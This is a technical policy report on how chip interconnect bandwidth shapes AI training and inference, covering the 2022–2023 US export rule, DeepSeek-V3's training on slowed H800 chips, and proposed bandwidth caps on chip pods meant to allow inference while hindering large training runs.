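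Arfeen and colleagues, at Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University, simulated training their 480-billion-parameter model with different domain sizes and a fixed batch of 16 million tokens. With about 8,000 GPUs, larger domains made little difference. With 32,000, each GPU ran at 87% of a reference speed in domains of 32 and at 68% in domains of eight. A run in domains of eight would therefore take about 28% longer than one in domains of 32. Domain size matters more at large scale because more replicas share the same batch, which lengthens the idle time in pipelines and leaves less computation to hide gradient averaging. Tensor parallelism can add chips without dividing the batch further, but only where the links are fast enough.

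Larger domains also lose more when a chip fails. If 64 GPUs share every layer, one failure can stop all 64. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that with 0.1% of a cluster's GPUs out of service, 94% would remain available for training. They propose software that lets the surviving GPUs in a domain keep training, which would recover most of the loss.

The closest thing to a measured comparison on identical chips comes from *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which reports that throughput rose by 20% once the software stopped scattering expert groups over several racks. That figure is for a reinforcement learning system, which both generates text and trains on it, so some of the gain may have come from generating text.

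Software can affect training speed as much as domain size does. *Mixture-of-Kittens* reports that new code for expert layers increased training throughput by 41% on the same hardware, 512 GPUs in NVL72 racks. In nearly half of the configurations tested, a simple baseline was faster than every specialised alternative, so developers may not yet be getting the full benefit of large domains. Better software also helps small domains. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) overlapped communication with computation, which kept throughput per GPU almost constant as a run grew from 480 to 1,440 GPUs. DeepSeek trained V3 on GPUs whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with US export rules.

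A large mixture-of-experts model can be trained even at low throughput. *X-MoE* (2025) reports training a 545-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs of a scientific supercomputer at a combined 10.44 PFLOPS, or about 10 trillion operations per second per GPU. The Megatron Core guide reports 368 trillion per H100 for DeepSeek-V3. The supercomputer's slower chips explain part of the gap, so the network can't account for all of it.

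### How training speed changes with scale-out bandwidth

Large dense models can train well on small scale-up domains. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a Swiss supercomputer with four GPUs per server and 25 GB/s of scale-out bandwidth per GPU. Training on 4,096 GPUs achieved about 80% of the ideal speed-up. The main obstacle was not bandwidth but the many small messages the software sent, each with its own delay, and the team improved performance by merging them into fewer, larger ones. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) attributes many slowdowns in real clusters to congestion and to individual chips that delay the rest. Training can therefore get less bandwidth from a link than the link is rated for.

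In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) recorded training runs and modelled how long a step would take on other networks. For Llama 70B on 128 GPUs, halving the scale-out bandwidth from 25 to 12.5 GB/s per GPU roughly doubled the step time. Above 100 GB/s, extra bandwidth saved little time, although doubling it again nearly doubled the cost of the network. Bandwidth barely affected the step time of Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, on 4,096 GPUs because computation took up most of the step. How sensitive a mixture-of-experts model is to the scale-out network depends on the size of its experts and where the developer places them.

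The study shows slow links delaying Llama's training much more than the formula for data parallelism would suggest, partly because it replays the recorded schedule at every bandwidth. A developer facing a lasting bandwidth cap would rearrange the work, for instance by using larger batches per replica or moving traffic onto faster links. The study also reports that Llama's step takes nearly 30 times as long at 2.5 GB/s. A tenfold cut from 25 GB/s cannot cause a slowdown that large if everything else stays the same, so the figure may refer to a faster baseline.

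Delay had the opposite pattern. Raising it from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond, roughly the delay over 200 kilometres of fibre, increased Grok-1's predicted step time on 4,096 GPUs from about 11 to 31 seconds. The same change increased step time by less than 0.3% on 16 GPUs. Delays of 1 to 50 microseconds, the range Bonato and colleagues expect within a data centre, had a negligible effect for both models.

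### Large domains can help inference more than training

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares two systems with the same generation of GPU, one with domains of 72 and the other with domains of eight. In the larger domain, DeepSeek-R1's experts could spread over 32 GPUs and stay on NVLink, at 900 GB/s per GPU. In the smaller one, any group wider than eight would have had to use 50 GB/s Ethernet, so the fastest configurations kept their groups to eight or fewer. The tests, from May 2026, measured output per GPU at different speeds for each user:

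| Tokens per second for each user | 72-GPU domain, tokens per second per GPU | 8-GPU domain, tokens per second per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 175 | 826 | 429 | 1.93 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

NVLink's advantage over Ethernet is greatest at the middle speed settings because expert traffic limits the speed there. Each pass through the model involves about 120 exchanges between GPUs. NVLink is fast enough for the GPUs to compute while most of the data is moving, but over Ethernet they would have to wait. The two systems are nearly equal at the slowest and fastest settings.

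This counts against the premise that permitted uses do not need fast links among many chips. SemiAnalysis places ordinary chat and reasoning services in the range where the large domain helps most. At 125 tokens per second, an operator restricted to eight-GPU domains would lose more than three-quarters of its output per GPU, whereas the training studies suggest losses closer to a fifth. The test covers only one model, and operators could recover much of the loss by accepting slower responses. Even so, a cap on domain size might well harm the services a government wants to allow more than the training it wants to restrain.

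### Which traffic each kind of cap would restrict

Caps on domain size or per-chip link bandwidth mainly affect tensor and expert traffic, which normally stays inside a replica. For the dense 480-billion-parameter model, a cap of eight GPUs per domain would still allow the eight-way tensor parallelism in the example. Only pipeline and gradient traffic would have to leave the domain, and together they average less than 1 GB/s per GPU. The cap would start to matter in clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, where the simulated loss appears.

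A cap of 100 GB/s on each chip's links would make the same model take about a third longer to train, because the tensor transfers would take 40% as long as the computation instead of 4%. The expert layers in the Qwen3 example need 290 GB/s, so they would take almost three times as long. Replicas could still average their gradients in both cases, provided that the cap did not apply to the scale-out network.

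By contrast, a boundary cap around each replica slows the exchange of gradients but not of activations. If the cap allowed 4.8 GB/s, the NVL72 in the first example would need at least 400 seconds to exchange the gradients from 40 seconds of computation. The developer could avoid most of that delay by exchanging updates rarely, or by spreading one replica over several pods so that activations cross the boundary as well.

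Mixture-of-experts models are vulnerable to both caps because they need more bandwidth inside the replica than dense models and have more gradients to average for each unit of computation. Either cap would give developers a reason to use fewer, wider experts or return to dense models, though they would lose some of the computational savings that experts provide.

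## The US limit of 600 gigabytes per second, 2022 to 2023

The only legal cap on per-chip link bandwidth so far was part of the US export controls on chips for China, and applied from 21 October 2022 to 17 November 2023. Nvidia complied by slowing the links on the chips it sold in China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about two thousand of these chips.

### Two conditions joined by "and"

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

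1. Its two-way transfer rate was 600 GB/s or more, added up over all inputs and outputs except connections to volatile memory.
2. Its performance score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

A chip reaches the 4,800 threshold if it performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. For both conditions, exporters had to use the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so officials could classify a chip without testing it. The Bureau reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial, which made the rule close to a ban for any chip above both thresholds.

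The thresholds matched Nvidia's A100, the main training chip before the H100. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of about 5,000, and its links carry 600 GB/s. The H100 has a score of about 16,000, and its links carry 900 GB/s.

Because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, a manufacturer could avoid it by keeping a chip below either threshold. Lowering the H100's score below 4,800 would have meant removing about 70% of its arithmetic speed. Bringing its links below 600 GB/s meant slowing them by only a third, and Nvidia chose that option. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting H800 has links of 400 GB/s instead of 900. The A800, an A100 with slower links, is also commonly listed at 400 GB/s. Both chips kept the arithmetic speed that matters for training.

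Nvidia kept the bandwidth of its chip-to-chip links well below 600 gigabytes per second, perhaps because the limit applied to the total across all inputs and outputs, including the connection between a GPU and its network card.

The H800's links carry 200 GB/s in each direction, and the H100's carry 450 GB/s. Eight H800s in one server would therefore count as eight separate chips under the 300 GB/s threshold used earlier to find the edge of a scale-up domain.

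The rule did little to limit the network between servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained that it had not intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment, and that it would not classify a router or switch as a computer under them. A Chinese company could therefore buy H800s with slow links and still connect its servers at full speed.

The 2022 rule also had a lower tier, for chips with either a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s or at least 8 trillion operations per second. The H800 exceeded both thresholds, but this tier was for anti-terrorism controls on countries such as Iran and North Korea and did not stop sales to China.

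### Why the Commerce Department dropped the bandwidth condition

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" from the parameters that identify restricted chips. It cited public comments, recent technological developments and its own analysis of how the first rule had affected national security.

In the text of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had learned some chips outside the 2022 controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It did not name the chips in that passage, but the A800 and H800 fit the description. The Bureau reached this judgement 14 months before DeepSeek published its account of V3, so the judgement was not based on that model.

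Under the new rule, a chip with a score of at least 4,800 needed a licence, whatever the speed of its links. The H800's score was more than three times that threshold. A data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its performance density was at least 5.92. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily described the rule as a "bright line" for chips that exceed either parameter. For chips somewhat below these levels, an exporter could notify the Bureau and wait 25 days for objections.

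The 2022 rule limited how fast permitted chips could communicate. The 2023 rule instead restricted more chips, and its density condition served part of the bandwidth condition's purpose by targeting buyers who combine many small chips.

In one reply to a public comment in the same document, the Bureau writes that it "retains" the transfer rate. This is probably a drafting error, because the thresholds described later in the document contain no transfer rate and the Bureau announced that it had removed the parameter.

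### How DeepSeek trained V3 on slowed chips

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server, using NVLink within servers and InfiniBand between servers. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek gave each server eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand cards to compensate for the H800's slower NVLink. That is 50 GB/s per GPU, the same as for an H100.

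The export rule therefore narrowed the speed gap between NVLink and InfiniBand. NVLink is nine times as fast as InfiniBand on an H100 but only four times as fast on an H800, and DeepSeek planned for 160 GB/s of usable NVLink bandwidth, 3.2 times that of InfiniBand. The company designed its training around that ratio in four ways.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, which depends heavily on fast links. Instead, it split the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Tensor parallelism also divides a model's memory needs among chips, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. It recalculated some intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them, moved a running average of the weights to CPU memory, and stored activations and some of the optimiser's data in smaller number formats.

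DeepSeek also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. Without this limit, the eight experts chosen for a token might sit in eight different servers, and the token would have to cross InfiniBand to reach each one. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each chosen server and arrives at the GPU in the same position as its sender. That GPU forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold its experts. Since NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, a token could use an average of 3.2 experts per server before NVLink became the slower part. Over four servers, that allows about 13 experts, and V3 uses eight. The limit restricts which experts a token can use, so the slow links may have reduced model quality as well as speed.

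Even with this limit, the exchange of tokens between servers took about as long as the computation. Had the chips waited for it, training would have taken roughly twice as long. DeepSeek's answer was a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which gives each GPU two pieces of work at once, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. Each piece alternates between computing and communicating:

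1. The GPU computes attention, the part of a layer that relates tokens to one another.
2. The network sends the tokens to their experts.
3. The experts compute.
4. The network returns the results.

While one piece is on the network, the GPU computes the other. The report claims that this hides nearly all of the communication.

DualPipe also feeds the batch into the pipeline from both ends, which reduces the time chips spend idle. For 16 stages, the report's formulas give idle time equal to 14 forward passes, compared with 45 for a common older schedule. These figures assume that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, that half of the backward pass is spent on weight gradients, and that communication adds no time to the overlapped passes. However, DeepSeek has to keep two copies of the parameters.

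Finally, DeepSeek reserved part of each chip for moving data. An H800 computes with 132 small processors called streaming multiprocessors. DeepSeek assigned 20 of these, about 15%, to sending tokens over InfiniBand, forwarding them to NVLink and receiving them. Its engineers wrote low-level instructions to make this traffic interfere less with computation on the rest of the chip.

### What the slower links cost

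DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours, so each H800 processed about 1,540 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token, which works out to about 386 trillion operations per second on each GPU. The guide to Nvidia's Megatron Core library lists 368 trillion for the same model on H100s, whose links are more than twice as fast.

The comparison is not controlled, because the two teams used different software and may have counted operations differently. The usual approximation of six operations for each parameter in use lowers DeepSeek's figure to about 340 trillion. But on either count, V3's training throughput with the H800's slower links was not far below what Nvidia's own library achieves with full-speed links.

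The penalty might have been modest even without DeepSeek's redesign. The traffic formulas given earlier imply that a dense model of 480 billion parameters with eight-way tensor parallelism would take about 4 to 8% longer to train on H800s than on H100s if the chips waited for every exchange inside a layer. A buyer could make up for that with a few more chips.

Much of DeepSeek's engineering dealt with a bottleneck that the rule did not create, the InfiniBand traffic between servers, which took as long as the computation. A developer who spread experts over eight servers of H100s would have had the same 50 GB/s per GPU. The 20 reserved processors served both InfiniBand and NVLink. The parts of the design most clearly due to the slowed NVLink are the lack of tensor parallelism and the smaller number of experts a token can use per server.

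The largest cost was probably the engineers' time, but DeepSeek gives no figure for it. DeepSeek puts the cost of V3's full training at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, but that excludes earlier research and test runs. A company with less skilled engineers might have lost more by using the same chips, but others could copy DeepSeek's methods once it had published them.

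### Whether a deeper cut could be absorbed

V3 is good evidence that developers can work around losing a little over half of NVLink bandwidth, but weak evidence about much deeper cuts. Overlapping communication with computation can hide the communication only while it takes no longer than the computation, and in V3 it already took almost as long.

Nvidia could have cut NVLink's usable bandwidth by more than a third, from 160 GB/s to 100 GB/s, without slowing this exchange. With eight experts in four servers, each token makes about two NVLink transfers for every InfiniBand transfer, so NVLink needs only twice InfiniBand's bandwidth.

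A limit of 150 GB/s, the rule's lower tier, would have restricted China far more. Because it counts all inputs and outputs, it would leave 75 GB/s in each direction for NVLink and the network card combined. The best split for V3 would give NVLink 50 GB/s and InfiniBand 25 GB/s, and the InfiniBand share is half the bandwidth DeepSeek had between servers. Communication would then take twice as long as computation, and the training run would take twice as long. With a limit of 15 GB/s, the run would take about 20 times as long.

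Those estimates hold V3's design fixed. DeepSeek could have responded by using fewer and wider experts, two servers per token instead of four, or a dense model. Each option would have lost some of the efficiency that made V3 cheap, but all were possible, so the estimates are closer to an upper bound on the delay than to a prediction of it.

Training V3 also took only about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many as the largest run known in 2024. In simulations by Arfeen and colleagues, domain size mattered mainly in clusters much larger than DeepSeek's, which had 2,048 GPUs, so the H800 might have been a greater handicap in a run ten times as large.

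### Interconnect returns as a criterion

With the bandwidth condition gone, Nvidia kept the links at full speed in its next chip for China, the H20, and reduced its computing performance instead. The H20's total processing performance is just under 2,400, low enough to avoid the 2023 thresholds, and its links carry 900 GB/s, like the H100's. The table shows how the two rules treated Nvidia's chips, including the later H200.

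| Chip | Performance score | Link bandwidth, two-way (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Required | Required |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | Not required | Required |
| H100 | about 16,000 | 900 | Required | Required |
| H800 | about 16,000 | 400 | Not required | Required |
| H20 | just under 2,400 | 900 | Not required | Not required |
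| H200 | about 16,000 | 900 | Required | Required |

In April 2025, the US government reportedly told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement reportedly covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. If so, interconnect bandwidth had become a criterion again. Unlike in 2022, fast links could be enough to restrict a chip with modest arithmetic speed, and the threshold was the rating of an existing product, the H20.

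The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a more systematic version that August, in a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, to the Commerce Secretary. Under his "rolling technical threshold", American companies could sell China only chips that are at most marginally better than the best chip China can produce in commercial quantities. Officials would use a yearly intelligence assessment to update the threshold, and would define it by four measures: total processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar wrote that the Bureau already used all four, although the thresholds described in its 2023 rule use only total processing performance and performance density.

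A rolling threshold would limit interconnect only weakly, because Huawei is strongest in fast links. The Ascend 910C already exceeds the 2022 limit. Huawei claims 2,000 GB/s for the Ascend 950, while each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 rack has 1,800 GB/s. Once Huawei produces the 950 in quantity, the interconnect measure would no longer exclude even those Nvidia GPUs, and only the other three measures could restrict them.

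Moolenaar warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" and asked officials to consider how chips perform when networked at scale, as well as their individual specifications. He proposed limiting China's total computing power to 10% of the American total, counting both imported and domestic chips. Such a limit does not depend on how the chips are connected, so better networking software would not weaken it the way DeepSeek's methods weakened the 2022 rule.

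US policy then moved towards allowing more sales. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), the Bureau replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and comparable chips with case-by-case review on 13 January 2026. To qualify, chips must reportedly stay within limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The H200's links run at 1.5 times the 2022 bandwidth limit, so the United States became willing to license a chip that exceeds both of its original limits.

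Under the licence terms that Tang and Tran describe, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them, and that total shipments will not exceed half the equivalent shipments to users in the United States. Buyers must identify who will use the chips, including over the cloud, and may not give outsiders unauthorised remote access. The chips must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff.

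Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Chinese companies could buy just under a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. They doubt that American officials can check how buyers use the chips in China. The Chinese government may keep purchases below the permitted number anyway, since it has reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases domestic chips.

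## Limits between groups of chips that allow use but not training

A boundary cap slows only the connection between a pod and everything outside it, leaving the links inside the pod at full speed, whereas the US rule slowed all of a chip's links. The pod can still serve users, but it can't average gradients with other pods at the usual rate. Published proposals set the cap between 125 kilobytes and 125 megabytes per second for each pod. The most detailed test so far used four GPUs.

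### From locked pods to slower cables

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a "Fixed Set" of chips in January 2024 with export controls in mind. The paper's subtitle, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to exempting chips that would otherwise fall under the US licensing rules. A chip that cannot join a large cluster might be acceptable to export when an ordinary one is not.

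*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Kulp co-wrote, explains how a fixed set of chips would work. The manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorises each one to exchange data at high speed only with the others. A root of trust, a protected part of the hardware on which the other security checks depend, secures the connections. A chip disables itself if it detects altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod.

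Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a strictly fixed pod would reject replacements. The looser version, an adjustable cap, gives each chip a cryptographic identity and a maximum number of partners, which a regulator can raise or lower. Chips could enforce the cap by encrypting everything they send, so that only chips with the right keys could join the cluster. The H100 already has encryption circuits for its connection to the CPU, but NVLink would probably need its own. In both versions, a few compromised devices might connect many pods, so tamper protection has to hold on almost every chip.

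A limit on cluster size has a different role in flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed in *Interim Report* (2024). FlexHEG would seal each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor that can block or encrypt data entering or leaving. Governments could load agreed rules into the processor, and each update would need signatures from a set number of parties. The processor might stop the chip from working unless its owner regularly installed the latest rules, perhaps every three months.

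Owners would reasonably fear that later updates could impose ever harsher rules. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest designing every chip so that it can always be returned to a minimal set of rules, such as one that restricts the size of clusters "and nothing else". A country that rejected later rules would still have working chips for small jobs. The proposal needs several years of development, and in 2024 Petrie and colleagues were unsure how secure the result would be. The three-part report *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) separates international agreements based on verification from those based on rulesets. A cluster limit that the chips enforce themselves would fall under an agreement based on rulesets.

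Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chip to the network equipment so that it could apply to chips already in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) likewise separates mechanisms on the chip from those in the surrounding network. The network version is quicker to introduce but needs more access, because inspectors and cameras have to watch the cables. Each pod might also need a metal enclosure to block hidden radio links. A limit in the network is easy to reverse, which would help if governments later decided that large training runs were safe, but would also make it easy for a government that abandoned the agreement to restore its fast links.

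### Where the one-megabit cap came from

Scher and Thiergart based their example on Llama 3.1 405B and a pod of 128 H100s, the size of one of the model's training replicas. Ordinary gradient averaging needs 131 GB/s, but they assumed that a developer could exchange updates a hundred times less often and compress each one a hundredfold, which would reduce the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. To make even this kind of training about a hundred times slower, they set the cap at 125 kilobytes per second (KB/s), or 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), in each direction.

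The cap is only about 1.5 times their estimate of 85 KB/s for inference at full capacity. That estimate allows 17 bits per token, but they expect that compression could reduce this to less than one, which would widen the margin.

Both hundredfold savings are rough. The first comes from experiments on models with up to 1.1 billion parameters, and the second from fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model. Scher and Thiergart multiplied them as a precaution and say that this is imprecise. They also calculated that a pipeline running across 128 pods would process 12.5 tokens per second under the cap, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. By comparison, Meta trained Llama at about 2.6 million tokens per second.

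The same cap would make a pod nearly unusable without an exception for loading models, because sending Llama's weights through it would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch, visible to inspectors, that restores the pod's fast connection at intervals, for example once every 48 hours. While the fast connection is on, the protection depends on checking what passes through it.

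### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin published their prototype on 30 July 2026 through MIRI's technical governance team. Aaron Scher, who had proposed the idea with Thiergart, supervised the project, so it is not an independent check.

The cluster consisted of two servers, or nodes, each of which had two Nvidia A100s and stood in for a pod. GPUs in the same node exchanged data at about 32 GB/s, much more slowly than over NVLink, and a single 12.5 GB/s Ethernet link joined the nodes. A program on each node counted the bytes the node sent and received and reported the counts to a central database every 15 seconds.

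| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model) | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo | Bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 KB/s |

Ordinary training used about 200,000 times as much bandwidth as text generation, and roughly 3,000 times as much as image generation at its peak. Video generation also stayed below 1 MB/s, because the nodes took so long to compute each five-second clip that they had little to send.

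Sarbakysh and Moskvin use these results to propose a cap of 1 MB/s between nodes. For monitoring without a hard cap, they suggest an alert when more than 2 GB crosses the link in an hour. The alert is stricter than the cap over a full hour, because the cap would allow 3.6 GB. A node that generated images at its peak rate for an hour would send about 2.5 GB and set off the alert while staying under the cap.

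The low-communication test used DiLoCo, in which nodes train independently and exchange updates only occasionally, in this test every 500 steps. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes. The exchanges were still far larger than anything inference produced, and the monitoring rule detected them.

This shows that the monitor could detect the run, but it doesn't show that a cap would have stopped it. At 1 MB/s, sending 100 gigabytes takes about 28 hours. The ordinary run needed about 83 minutes to send its 10 terabytes at 2 GB/s. If the DiLoCo run took about as long as the ordinary run, a hard cap of 1 MB/s would have slowed it roughly 20-fold, much less than the hundredfold slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard as prohibitive.

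A production pod might do better or worse. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks computes nearly 300 times as fast as a node in the test, so with batches of the same size it would need to exchange updates far more often. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran only a basic version of DiLoCo, and compression alone might reduce traffic by more than the 20-fold margin if Scher and Thiergart's assumption is right.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge other limitations of their work. They tested models that fit on one or two GPUs, whereas production services spread a model over dozens, often in several servers. They left out the caching that real services use to avoid repeating work, and they did not test reinforcement learning. The monitoring software is easy to spoof. Loading the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model at 1 MB/s would take about 39 hours.

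The 15-second sampling interval can also hide short bursts, so they consider total volume a more reliable signal than speed at any moment. The inspector must still decide what caused an alert. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the general dilemma for verification: if inspectors excuse anomalies as malfunctions, cheating becomes safer, but if they treat each one as a violation, false alarms will wreck the agreement. A hard cap partly avoids this problem because it slows traffic regardless of the cause.

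Another team, Amodo, built a bandwidth limiter in 2026 that works on a single server tray. It uses data processing units, which are network adapters with their own processors, so the limit runs on separate hardware instead of in a program on the monitored server. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of MIRI's prototype. Sarbakysh and Moskvin count Amodo's success as support for the approach but give no speeds or test results from it.

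Companies already use a related control to protect model weights. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave its systems so that stealing the weights would be slow. Such a limit usually applies to data leaving a whole data centre, and it must be lower to prevent theft than to prevent training. If sending a model's weights took ten hours, that might deter anyone from exchanging gradients at every training step, but a thief could still steal the weights by waiting ten hours.

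### Lucid's rack-sized pods

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* applies a boundary cap to current hardware. Lucid sells tools for verifying what AI chips do, so it has a commercial interest in the approach. An AI research tool running on Anthropic's Claude generated the calculations in the design brief's appendix. When Lucid published the brief, nobody had built the system or tried to defeat it, though the company planned a proof of concept at a partner's cluster.

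Each pod is one GB200 NVL72 rack. A device at the edge of the rack limits traffic to 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. Users' requests reach the pods only through a router that picks a pod at random from a group of at least 100. The random choice is meant to stop pods from passing data to one another in the fixed order that pipeline parallelism requires. Cameras, sealed enclosures and spot checks protect the equipment.

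Lucid set the cap by estimating the most traffic that legitimate inference could produce. It assumes a frontier model with 6 trillion parameters, whose weights, at one byte each, fill 6 of the rack's 13.5 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The rack could read at most about 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, plus a generous allowance for encryption and formatting, that is 5 or 6 MB/s. Requests full of images could need 30 to 60 MB/s, so the cap is at least twice what the heaviest case needs.

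The brief estimates that, under these restrictions, training a model ten times as large, with 60 trillion parameters, would take at least 350 times as long or require at least 350 times as many GPUs. A run of about 10²⁷ operations would take around four years even on 10,000 racks (720,000 GPUs). Lucid's central estimates of this multiple are higher, between 1,000 and 10,000.

### Why the estimate depends on a model too big for a pod

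Training needs far more memory than inference. At Lucid's deliberately low figure of 8 bytes per parameter, a 60-trillion-parameter model needs 480 terabytes to train. A rack has 30.5 terabytes, including the memory attached to its CPUs, so one copy of the model has to span 16 racks. Activations then have to cross the slow boundaries for every token, and exchanging gradients less often doesn't reduce that traffic.

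The appendix puts the slowdown at:

slowdown = t × 2(S − 1) × a ÷ (f × β)

Here t is the number of tokens per second that each rack would contribute without restrictions (12,000), and S is the number of racks per copy (16). Each token crosses the 15 boundaries between racks once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. The variable a is the size of each transfer, about 8 kilobytes after fourfold compression. The cap is β, and f is the share of racks that can use a given transfer. This share is about one in 16 because the router may deliver the transfer to a rack that holds a different part of the model. The result is about 370, which Lucid rounds down to 350.

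The cap accounts for a factor of only about 24 in that result, and random routing accounts for the remaining factor of 16. The appendix warns that the slowdown could fall to about 25-fold if the operator chose which pods share a router. It recommends that auditors assign the pods at random and reshuffle them regularly.

Both factors are smaller for smaller models. The first row below is Lucid's case. The other rows apply Lucid's formula to smaller models with the same compression and the same number of values per token, and assume that computation per token falls in proportion to model size.

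| Parameters | Memory for training | Racks per copy | Slowdown from traffic inside a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 trillion | 480 TB | 16 | about 370 times |
| 12 trillion | 96 TB | 4 | about 75 times |
| 6 trillion | 48 TB | 2 | about 25 times |
| 1.5 trillion | 12 TB | 1 | none |

Smaller models usually represent each token with fewer values, which would lower the middle two figures further. At 1.5 trillion parameters, a whole copy of the model fits inside one rack, and only updates between replicas have to leave it. Random routing adds no penalty for these updates, because every replica receives the same average of them.

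In the earlier example of a dense model with 480 billion parameters, the cap might then achieve little. One rack needed 48 GB/s to average gradients when each step covered a million tokens. If the racks exchanged updates every 500 steps, as in the MIRI test, the average bandwidth needed would fall to 96 MB/s, which is below Lucid's cap. A mixture-of-experts model with about ten parameters for each one it uses per token would need around 1 GB/s, eight times the cap. These estimates hold only if a large model learns as well with rare exchanges as with frequent ones.

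Lucid claims that the cap and the router would keep training runs, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, from spreading efficiently over many pods, though the 96 MB/s figure casts doubt on this for a dense model. Lucid does not claim to stop such runs inside a single pod, and leaves them to a later system in which inspectors would rerun samples of the work.

The design is therefore best suited to an agreement that freezes the size of frontier models. It could make training a much larger model very expensive, if a real test confirms the calculation. It offers much less protection against better training of models that fit in a rack, and larger models will fit as racks gain memory.

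### The caps compared

The three caps apply to pods of very different computing power, so the table also gives each cap per PFLOPS.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Lucid Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips behind each cap | 128 H100s | 2 A100s | 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack |
| Cap | 125 KB/s | 1 MB/s | 125 MB/s |
| Cap per PFLOPS of BF16 compute | about 1 KB/s | about 1,600 KB/s | about 700 KB/s |
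| Time to send 810 GB, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B | 75 days | 9 days | 1.8 hours |

Lucid's cap is 125 times as high as the one in MIRI's prototype, but it allows less than half as much bandwidth per unit of computing power. Applying the prototype's 1 MB/s cap to a modern rack would slow ordinary text inference, since the earlier estimate for 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 was 1.4 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart's 125 KB/s cap would allow less than a tenth of what that rack needs.

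Their cap would also forbid much image generation. In MIRI's test, image output from only two older GPUs peaked at more than five times the 125 KB/s cap. To address this, Scher and Thiergart suggested limiting most pods to text and putting the others under closer oversight. They also considered capping only the data that leaves a pod, so that users could still send images to a model that replies in text.

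Lucid's cap would be high enough for images, but the rest of its design would restrict how companies serve models. A pod could only answer inference requests. To search the web or run code, a model would have to send the instruction outside the pod, where other software would execute it and return the result as a new request. Lucid expects modest re-engineering for ordinary text services and much more disruption for fine-tuning, interactive debugging and direct access to stored data.

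Random routing would especially burden AI agents, which call a model many times during one task. Services normally keep already processed text in memory for the next call. Under Lucid's design, the next call would probably reach a different pod, which would have to process all the text again. If an agent made 50 calls while its text grew steadily to 100,000 tokens, the pods would process about 2.5 million tokens instead of 100,000. Lucid allowed for the extra traffic when it set the cap, but has not measured the loss of performance and says the effect needs more research.

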